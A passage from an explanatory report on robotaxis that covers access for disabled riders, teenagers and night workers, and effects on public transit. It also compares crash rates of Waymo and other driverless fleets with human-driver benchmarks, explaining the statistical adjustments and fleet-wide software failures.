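Stopher and colleagues wanted 75 participants, including a control group of 25. Seventy-two people signed up, but only 51 completed the first survey and 35 the second, held during the trial, which was too few for a proper control group. In the second survey, 59 percent said they had taken more RideChoice trips since Waymo joined. Participants used Waymo significantly more than the other services between midnight and 6 a.m. Seventy percent strongly agreed that the Waymo service was safe, compared with 29 percent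 for the usual cars.

The extra trips are consistent with unmet need, but they don't show that automation met it. Customers might have travelled just as much in a human-driven taxi with a flat $3 fare. The participants were volunteers, were younger on average than other RideChoice customers, and received incentives for riding. Stopher and colleagues warn against applying the results to anyone else, even other RideChoice customers.

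### Blind riders

For blind adults, the first advantage of a robotaxi is that it has no driver to turn them away. U.S. law requires drivers to accept guide dogs, but Kagan-Kans (2026), in *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people*, cites an online survey in which 73 percent of ride-hailing users with guide dogs reported dropped trips, as did nearly half of those who used canes or sighted guides. NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* describes drivers who pull up, see Claire Stanley's guide dog and refuse the ride. Stanley, a director of advocacy at the American Council of the Blind, told a hearing in Washington, "I experienced freedom," when describing a first robotaxi trip.

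Blind and low-vision riders can have trouble finding an automated vehicle (AV) and getting out in the right place. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 American adults. Of the 35 blind or low-vision respondents who had ridden in an AV, 49 percent called the experience fully accessible, compared with 75 percent of sighted riders. Some of the blind or low-vision riders could not find the car because it made no sound to guide them. Others got out some way from their destination, and one of them could set the drop-off point precisely only with a pin on the app's map.

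The sample is small and covers more than robotaxis. Of the AV riders surveyed, 41 percent had ridden in a "self-driving Tesla", which in 2025 often meant a Level 2 car with its owner behind the wheel.

Software can fix many of these problems. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes a button that sounds the car's horn, full spoken narration during the ride, and a setting that has the car stop on the rider's side of the street, though some riders may still have to walk for a few minutes. Blind people seem willing to put up with the faults. In the survey, 47 percent of blind and low-vision respondents called the development of AVs "extremely important", compared with 12 percent of sighted respondents.

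Cost is a harder obstacle to remove. Only 36 percent of the AV riders could afford a ride whenever they wanted one, and 18 percent could not afford another ride at all. Almost three-quarters of the sample had a university degree, so disabled Americans in general would find rides harder to afford.

### Wheelchair users

A person who cannot leave their wheelchair cannot use a robotaxi. With no driver to help, the rider has to get the chair in, secure it, fasten the restraints and get out. Of the 159 people with physical disabilities in the survey, 68 did not drive, but only nine had ever ridden in an automated vehicle.

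Streetsblog's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026) reports that no wheelchair-accessible car meets Waymo's specifications. Electric cars make the problem worse because their bulky batteries sit in the floor, where a ramp would need to go. Zoox designed its own vehicle but did not make room for a wheelchair.

Tesla told the Washington city council in July 2026 that it was developing a wheelchair-accessible AV but gave no date, according to a Chinese news report, *特斯拉确认开发轮椅无障碍自动驾驶汽车* (钟, 2026). Its Cybercab has seats at wheelchair height, which help only people who can move from their wheelchair to the seat.

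For now, Waymo sends a vehicle with a human driver to riders who need wheelchair access. Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* explains how to book one through the app in San Francisco and Los Angeles. These rides still need a driver, whose wage robotaxis are supposed to save, so cheaper automated rides would not make them cheaper.

Nevada requires AV companies to provide an accessible vehicle on request. In August 2026 the state let Waymo deploy 1,000 cars around Las Vegas before the company had contracted with anyone to provide accessible rides. Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned the state to stop the launch, and Waymo replied that it would comply with the law. Nevada had also approved 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 for Uber's subsidiary Aviari, according to News From The States.

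In March 2026 a letter to the City of San Diego (2026) asked for at least a tenth of Waymo's fleet there to be wheelchair-accessible at all hours, with waits as short as everyone else's. A tenth of the fleet would not be enough to equalise waits. If cars are scattered at random, cutting their number to a tenth multiplies the average distance to the nearest one by the square root of ten, so the nearest accessible car would be about 3.2 times as far away as the nearest car of any kind. Waymo's average drive to a pick-up in California, 0.8 miles, would become about 2.5 miles for riders who need an accessible car. To equalise the waits, the operator would have to hold accessible cars in reserve or make a larger share of the fleet accessible.

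Disabled residents of Washington disagree about whether robotaxis should start service before wheelchair-accessible ones exist. Wheelchair users fear that companies allowed to launch without accessible cars will be slow to build them. They point to Uber and Lyft, which the city exempted from the accessibility quota for taxis. Kagan-Kans reports that accessible taxi service declined over the following decade. Blind residents answer that they would have to wait years for a vehicle they don't need.

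Requiring companies to provide equal wait times from the first day, with human drivers where necessary, seems the better compromise. Blind people could ride at once, and each year without an accessible robotaxi would cost the company money. Smith and Wansley add that NHTSA could use its authority over vehicle safety standards to encourage accessible designs.

### Teenagers

Teenagers can usually board a robotaxi and use the app without trouble, so their main obstacle is the rules, which vary by state. California bars most passenger carriers, including Uber and Lyft, from taking minors without an adult, while Waymo introduced accounts for 14- to 17-year-olds in the Phoenix area in 2025.

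The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) brought a case against Waymo at California's Public Utilities Commission in March 2026. SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) includes press reports of parents letting teenagers ride alone in Waymos, and the plans Uber and Lyft filed in 2016 for keeping minors out. Uber's plan relied on its drivers, who could ask a young passenger's age, cancel the trip and report it. Uber also accepted that a driver worried about a minor's safety might reasonably complete the ride and report it afterwards.

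A robotaxi has no driver to make that judgement. In June 2026 a witness in Santa Monica saw youths, one of whom looked eight or nine years old, hanging out of the windows of a moving Waymo. The company suspended the account, according to *LA’s Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* (Pearl, 2026).

Checking every rider's identity would keep more minors out, but it would also exclude some adults. Uber made this argument in 2016, citing an estimate that as many as 11 percent of US citizens lacked government photo identification, and that those without it were more likely to be old, poor or members of a minority. An account that a parent opens and supervises would avoid most of that problem, though California would have to change its rule first.

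### Night shifts outside the centre

A warehouse worker who finishes at 2 a.m., ten miles from home and after the last bus, faces no legal or physical barrier to taking a robotaxi. But one has to be available, at a fare the worker can afford on a warehouse wage.

In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service area across five metropolitan areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that California's approval in August covers Sacramento and the area from Los Angeles to the Mexican border as well as the Bay Area, but that Waymo will expand into these areas gradually.

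Operators have a reason to serve busy districts first, because their cars travel shorter distances without passengers there. A map of the service area doesn't show how long people wait in its poorer parts, and California's regulator redacts the neighbourhood figures that could show this.

Long trips also became slower in November 2026, when Waymo stopped using all US freeways after a ban in California. It had previously used them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A ten-mile trip takes 12 minutes on a freeway at 50 miles an hour and 30 minutes on city streets at 20.

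An operator that buys cars for the daytime has plenty idle at 2 a.m., so an extra ride then costs it little more than electricity, wear and some driving without a passenger. RideChoice customers' heavy use of Waymo after midnight suggests there is demand for some of those cars.

At Waymo's average of about $5.20 a mile, the worker's 10-mile ride home costs $52, or $13,000 over 250 shifts, several times the yearly cost of an old used car. At the forecast $1.30 a mile, those rides would cost $3,250. Adding a $2.50 bus ride to work each day brings the total to about $3,900, compared with $4,500 to drive both ways in the old car. The worker would save about $600 a year but would have no car for shopping.

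### Buses and paratransit

Critics fear that robotaxis will take riders and fares from public transport. An agency that loses riders may run fewer buses, which makes the remaining passengers wait longer and drives more of them away. Streetsblog adds that buses are accessible to wheelchair users and robotaxis are not, so the people with the fewest alternatives would lose most. More cars on the road would also slow the buses.

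Transit agencies have lost little fare revenue to robotaxis so far. Waymo made about 41,000 trips a day in California in December 2025. If 47 percent of them replaced a bus ride, with 1.4 passengers per trip and a $2.50 fare, agencies would lose about $25 million a year, while the state's largest agencies spend billions. The 47 percent is a high estimate because that figure, from the UC Davis survey, also covers trips that replaced walking, cycling and carpooling. The loss would matter if robotaxis carried ten or twenty times as many people, or if voters who no longer used buses stopped wanting to pay for them.

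Smith and Wansley reply that robotaxis could replace routes that few people use, freeing money for busy ones. Zainal and Harper, both at Carnegie Mellon University, tested this idea for a research centre at UCLA, using 2022 passenger counts from Pittsburgh, whose transit agency had proposed ending 41 routes. They ranked 96 routes by cost per passenger outside weekday rush hours, then modelled replacing either the nine or the 41 most expensive routes with SAVs at those times, with each passenger riding alone.

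The last row of the table is a further calculation that replaces their SAV operating cost, roughly $2 a mile, with Waymo's average fare of $5.20.

| Off-peak, over one year | Worst 9 routes | Worst 41 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average passengers per bus trip | 7 | 10 |
| Service with nobody aboard | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bus kilometres removed | 324,000 | 4.05 million |
| SAV kilometres added | 762,000 | 16.9 million |
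| Net benefit, Zainal and Harper | $3.75 million | $36.2 million |
| Net benefit at $5.20 a mile | $2.3 million | $3.8 million |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from lower labour costs. Zainal and Harper put wages at $12.86 of the $14.64 it costs to run a bus for a kilometre, and assumed that one person could supervise 25 SAVs. They left out the cost of buying the cars. At Waymo's prices, about 60 percent of the benefit remains on the nine worst routes, but only about a tenth on the 41 routes. Those figures are probably too high, because an agency that needs buses and drivers for rush hour saves less than the average cost of a trip when it cancels one at midday.

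Replacing buses with SAVs could also increase traffic. In the smaller case, congestion costs fell slightly because the SAVs drove only 2.35 times as far as the buses, just under the 2.5 at which the two would cause equal congestion. But Zainal and Harper counted only the distance with passengers aboard. If the SAVs drove more than 6 percent of their miles empty, congestion costs would rise, and at Waymo's 44 percent they would drive 4.2 times as far as the buses. In the larger case, congestion and pollution rose even without empty miles. Shared vans would reduce the extra driving, but the existing buses already carry seven to ten passengers per trip.

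Robotaxis might save more on paratransit, the door-to-door service that American agencies must provide for people whose disabilities keep them off ordinary buses. These trips are expensive because each one needs a driver but carries only a few passengers. Lowering their cost was one aim of the Valley Metro trial. But robotaxis can take only the riders who need the least help, so agencies must still provide the most expensive trips.

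Cutting bus routes can also reduce paratransit, because the Americans with Disabilities Act requires agencies to provide it only near their fixed routes and during the same hours. Ending a night bus, for example, can end the right to a paratransit ride along that route at night. A city that replaces the bus with robotaxis would therefore need to write requirements for wheelchair access, waiting times and fares into the contract.

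## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Before robotaxis had a safety record, many proponents suggested that automation could prevent nearly all serious crashes, citing NHTSA's claim that 94 percent are due to human error. The figure comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes that NHTSA's investigators studied at the scene between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they normally recorded one "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. In 94 percent of cases, they assigned that reason to a driver.

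The last failure before a crash is often only one of several. If a driver doing 45 miles an hour on a wide, unlit street hits someone crossing far from the nearest crosswalk, investigators would record the driver's speed or inattention, although a street light or a narrower road might also have prevented the crash. NHTSA's fact sheet *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) warns readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport disasters, complained that AV companies had used the 94 percent figure to claim their cars would fix the problem. NHTSA had removed the figure from its website within days of an earlier interview in which Homendy objected to it.

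Software that replaces a human driver can also make mistakes. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had difficulty identifying her, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made a more careful estimate from the same survey. Its researchers sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes by type (*Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, 2020). Errors of perception alone, such as distraction, accounted for 23 percent of crashes, and drivers who were drunk, ill or asleep accounted for another 10 percent. The researchers assumed that automation would prevent this third of crashes if every vehicle were automated and no sensor ever failed. The other two-thirds involved errors such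 as speeding, misjudging a gap or swerving the wrong way, and a car programmed to take the same risks as people might still crash in those ways.

Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds* reports that Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry consortium, objected that the researchers had wrongly limited automation to fixing perception errors and incapacity. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but Jessica Cicchino, one of the researchers, told Claims Journal (2020) that the study aimed to show what would happen if companies didn't address the other errors. The one-third estimate is for cars that see better than people but otherwise drive like them. Because a company can also program its cars to keep to the speed limit and leave more room, actual crash records are needed to determine how many crashes they prevent.

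### Building a human benchmark

Researchers compare an AV's crash rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers. The benchmark is easy to get wrong because companies and drivers report different crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and until June 2025 that included almost any physical contact. Most human crash data come from the police, who generally record a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. In 41 percent of the collisions between vehicles or with objects that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour, and few people would call the police about such a minor collision.

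Researchers compare outcomes recorded for both automated vehicles (AVs) and human drivers, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Towing is not a good basis for comparison because companies tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in the federal reports in which only the AV was towed, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

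A fair comparison also has to cover similar roads. City streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and freeway driving is different again. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and weight the human rate by where the company's cars drive.

The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes. The share for minor crashes is higher and less certain: telephone surveys for NHTSA put it at 47 percent of all crashes in 1981 and about 30 percent in 2010. Put together, the adjustments are:

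**Human benchmark = (human crash rate in each area, weighted by the AV's miles there) / share of crashes that people report**

Suppose that police in one city record 1,000 cars in injury crashes over 500 million miles, or 2.0 per million. The rate is 4.0 in the centre and 1.5 in the suburbs, where people drive four times as many miles. Robotaxis drive half their miles in the centre, so the human rate weighted to match is 2.75. Dividing by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that people report, corrects for unreported crashes and raises the rate to 4.04. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 2.0 would match human drivers on the unadjusted figure but have about half their crash rate on the adjusted one. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they can double the benchmark.

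In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make its cars look far worse than they are.

### Waymo's own comparison

Most of what researchers know about the safety of driverless cars concerns Waymo, and Waymo's staff did much of the research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. The researchers divided crashes into eleven types and built a human benchmark for each from police records and traffic data for the areas where the cars ran. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between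 vehicles at intersections.

Waymo uses the same method on its public safety page, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The last two columns below are calculated from the differences and percentages on that page.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers |
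|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | 437 |
| Airbag in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | about 13 | 288 |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance, and they have barely changed as the mileage grew. An earlier paper by Kusano's team found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. In Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, a journalist reported 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of 2024, 83 percent fewer than the 78 expected of human drivers.

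Intersections account for much of the difference. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles there, while Waymo's cars had 15. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The reduction was proportionally smallest in rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The Waymo is usually the vehicle hit from behind, and keeping to the speed limit and stopping fully at every line does little to prevent that.

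Waymo chose the benchmark for its own safety comparison, but its crash counts come from reports it must file by law, and anyone can download the list and check the totals. The mileage is harder to check because only Waymo knows it, though it is consistent with what the company reports to California's regulator. The quarterly filings that Abdelhalim analysed show 86.3 million miles in the state to December 2025, and Waymo's safety page shows 149.5 million to June 2026. That implies about 10.5 million miles a month in early 2026, up from roughly 8.5 million in December, which is plausible for a growing service. But both figures come from Waymo, so their consistency doesn't independently confirm the mileage.

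The correction for unreported crashes has a modest effect on the reduction in injury crashes. Without it, the injury benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56 and the reduction from 82 to 74 percent. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks include no such correction.

Waymo also compares its cars with the average human driver, an average that includes people who are drunk, texting or exhausted. This is the right comparison for estimating how a city's crash rate changes when robotaxis replace typical cars. It doesn't show that a Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person, who would crash less often than average. Researchers can't easily build a benchmark for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

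### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a different measure, third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold a driver responsible for their losses. Di Lillo and colleagues first studied 3.8 million driverless miles and found no injury claims and 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers in the same postal areas. Over 25.3 million miles in four cities, there were 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

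The second study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, because robotaxis have the latest brakes and airbags while many of the cars people drive are old. Against human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Those newer cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property claims than the average car, so vehicle age explains only a little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

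Insurance claims do not depend on what people report to the police, though they miss small damage that drivers settle privately. They also leave out many crashes that the robotaxi did not cause, since the insurer of a stopped robotaxi seldom pays when another car hits it. This probably explains why the reduction in claims is larger than the reduction in injury crashes of all kinds. Swiss Re did this work with Waymo, so it is more useful as a second kind of data than as an independent check.

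### The Insurance Institute's study

IIHS published the most independent comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They kept 736 after excluding incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris.

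The researchers accounted for unreported human crashes by lowering the AV count rather than raising the human one. All three judged from written accounts whether a reasonable person would have reported each AV crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent).

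| | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 4% higher |

The Austin result means almost nothing because it is based on only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 percent lower than human drivers', and with three it would have been 55 percent higher. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

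San Francisco is more puzzling. Waymo's page shows a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there, but IIHS found its smallest reduction in crashes overall in the same city. Most of the disagreement comes from the two teams' different crash rates for human drivers. The table compares those rates, in cars involved in injury crashes per million miles.

| | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes | IIHS's human rate |
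|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues' without that correction. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and quieter places around the bay, because the federal government publishes mileage for that area. Waymo was driving mainly in the city itself at the time, and its benchmark gives the most weight to the streets its cars use most, so it is the better match in principle. But estimates of how much safer the cars are in San Francisco vary greatly with the streets included, and IIHS's 35 percent is the cautious estimate.

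The researchers also had to rely on the companies' own accounts of the crashes. As a check, they looked at whether each federal report mentioned police involvement. It did in 16 percent of the crashes they had judged not worth reporting, 42 percent of those they were unsure about and 68 percent of the rest. They concluded that their count was conservative, but it appears not to be, because those percentages come to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymos alone, police were involved in about 83 crashes instead of 64, and the reduction would be 59 percent. Even that is a large reduction, and the true figure is probably higher, because police officers may attend a crash without filing a report.

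Conditions also differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets, their crashes would tend to be milder. Darkness may have put Waymo at a disadvantage, since 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, and human crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of the cities in these studies gets much snow.

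### Cars with nobody to injure

Some of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats rather than better driving, because a robotaxi on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside to get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Of the crashes involving empty Waymos, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when somebody was aboard.

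Jang used crashes from every operator that reports to NHTSA to estimate how much of the gap in injury rates between human-driven and driverless cars is due to driverless cars travelling empty. Among the more severe crashes, 66 percent of those involving human-driven cars injured someone, compared with 28 percent of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen.

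The IIHS figures allow a rough correction to Waymo's injury rate, which was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers. If crashes of empty cars had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 38 percent more injury crashes, and the reduction would have been about 74 percent. Waymo also makes the strong point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crash rate shows as large a reduction as its injury rate. Empty cars make Waymo's driving look somewhat safer than it is, but most of the reduction remains after the correction.

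Empty miles affect the comparison in a second way, because crash rates are measured per mile driven and each ride also requires empty miles. With 44 percent of its miles empty, as in California, a Waymo drives 1.79 miles for every mile of the passenger's ride. Its injury-crash rate is 18 percent of the human benchmark, so over the whole trip, including the empty miles, it has about 32 percent as many injury crashes as the passenger's own car would. Using IIHS's figure for police-reportable crashes, it has 57 percent as many. The extra driving removes a good part of the safety gain, particularly on the more cautious IIHS estimate, but is far from cancelling it.

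According to Waymo's page, an 80 percent increase in miles driven would cancel the safety gain, but this understates the company's own case. With 82 percent fewer crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 times as far as the cars they replaced to cause as many crashes. This comparison assumes that robotaxis replace cars. Homendy estimated that commuting by train was 18 times safer than driving, so a rider who switches from a train to a robotaxi may well be taking on more risk.

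### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

These results don't show whether robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. Deaths are so rare per mile that even a dangerous fleet might go a long time without one. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers since 2014.

Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is:

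**P(no deaths) = e^(−r × m)**

We can be 95 percent confident that a fleet is safer than human drivers if it drives so far without a death that a fleet only as safe as they are would have at most a 5 percent chance of doing the same. This requires r × m to reach 3.0, which takes about 273 million miles at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles and 214 million at 1.4. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated a distance of 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), and their result became a standard argument that test driving alone could never prove AVs safe. No company was near that distance in 2016. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026 and had driven 271.3 million by the end of June.

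The IIHS study is a better benchmark for Waymo than the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads. Human drivers in that study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, saying it still has too few miles for a meaningful result. IIHS found none through the end of 2024. Waymo's safety page groups any fatal crashes with those that caused serious injuries, and the total is roughly three, so probably zero to three were fatal. The number could be higher if Waymo could not get the police reports for some fatal crashes. The table shows the probability that a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have so few fatal crashes by chance.

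| Waymo's fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance that an average human record would be as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

With two or three fatal crashes, the evidence would suggest fewer deaths but fall short of the usual 95 percent standard. If the count stayed at three, Waymo would meet the standard at about 350 million miles, a distance it was on course to reach in late 2026. Another fatal crash would increase the mileage needed, whoever caused it.

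Measuring a modest improvement takes far longer. If AVs caused 20 percent fewer deaths than Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, then over 5 billion miles human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and AVs about 44. That difference of 11 is only slightly larger than what chance would often produce. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 20 years to reach 5 billion.

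Other kinds of evidence are quicker to gather but weaker. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation of its own software can't substitute for a record on the road. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence because serious injuries and deaths often come from the same kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's cars probably prevent deaths on the streets where they run, though nobody can yet say how many.

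### Other operators

All the crash rates so far are for Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

Cruise's record shows that Waymo's results don't represent the whole industry. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that IIHS judged worth reporting, 32 of them in San Francisco. Human drivers in that area have 2.4 such crashes per million miles, so Cruise's cars would have had to drive about 13 million miles there to match the human rate. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in October 2023, and Waymo didn't pass that distance in San Francisco until the end of 2024. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, analyzed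 about 750,000 driverless miles from Cruise and found that its cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

Side-on collisions made up 29 percent of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17 percent of Waymo's. IIHS judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of its crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo, but there were so few crashes that this difference could be due to chance.

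Zoox had ten reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024. None was recorded as driverless, so they are weak evidence about the service it runs now. A small operator could get useful evidence fairly soon, because by the Poisson formula a fleet needs only about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash to show that it beats the human rate of 4.06 per million miles. The public could also check this if companies published their mileage.

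Tesla publishes crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system used with a person watching the road. It says drivers using the system go about 1.5 million miles between minor collisions off the highway, compared with 0.23 million for the average American driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes two problems with such comparisons: they measure a person and a computer together, and they use the average car as the benchmark rather than a similar car with a similar owner. Tesla's supervised figures can't show how its robotaxis would perform without a person to catch their mistakes.

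Baidu's Apollo Go operates in China, where the US crash-reporting order does not apply, so none of these studies includes it. An IIHS-style comparison of Apollo Go with human drivers in China would add more to the evidence than another study of Phoenix.

Jang's study compares types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between a fifth and a half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share. In rear-end collisions serious enough to count, the driverless car seldom hit the other car from behind. This held when Jang excluded Waymo, though with few crashes. An AI model sorted the crashes by type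 and got about three-quarters right where Jang could check it. It labelled too many crashes as single-vehicle ones, so correcting its errors would strengthen that result, but Jang could not check the turning crashes in the same way. The study also doesn't measure how often a company's cars crash.

The Level 4 classification describes who does the driving but not how well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Nobody sells rides in it, but a city that allows "Level 4 vehicles" without asking for evidence cannot tell such a system from Waymo's.

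### Failures that affect a whole fleet

Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so a flaw in how it handles stopped school buses, for example, appears everywhere the company operates, whereas a human driver's mistake involves only that driver.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing to let children on or off. The Austin school district counted at least 19 cases, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo issued a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. The cars had not hit any children, so these incidents did not appear in the injury figures, which can miss dangerous driving until someone is hurt.

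A flaw shared across a fleet can also disable many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the street until the company suspended its service. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. A few staff can oversee many cars on an ordinary day, but the low-cost fleet in the earlier example, with one worker for every five vehicles, would have been badly short of help that evening. Heavy rain could cause a similar problem, since a storm can flood many streets within an hour and software that misjudges the depth of water on one street will misjudge it on all of them.

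Stalled cars cause few crashes but can block a fire engine, a risk that crash rates don't measure. As Waymo expanded to new cities, its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

A single software update can fix a fault in every car in a fleet, whereas human drivers' habits can't be corrected all at once. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles after some had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers. But an update can also introduce a new fault across the whole fleet. The fleet's safety record is weak evidence about a new version, because Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions and the newest has driven very few of them. The confidence intervals in these studies also assume that crashes are independent of each other. If one faulty update caused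 several crashes, the published intervals would be too narrow.

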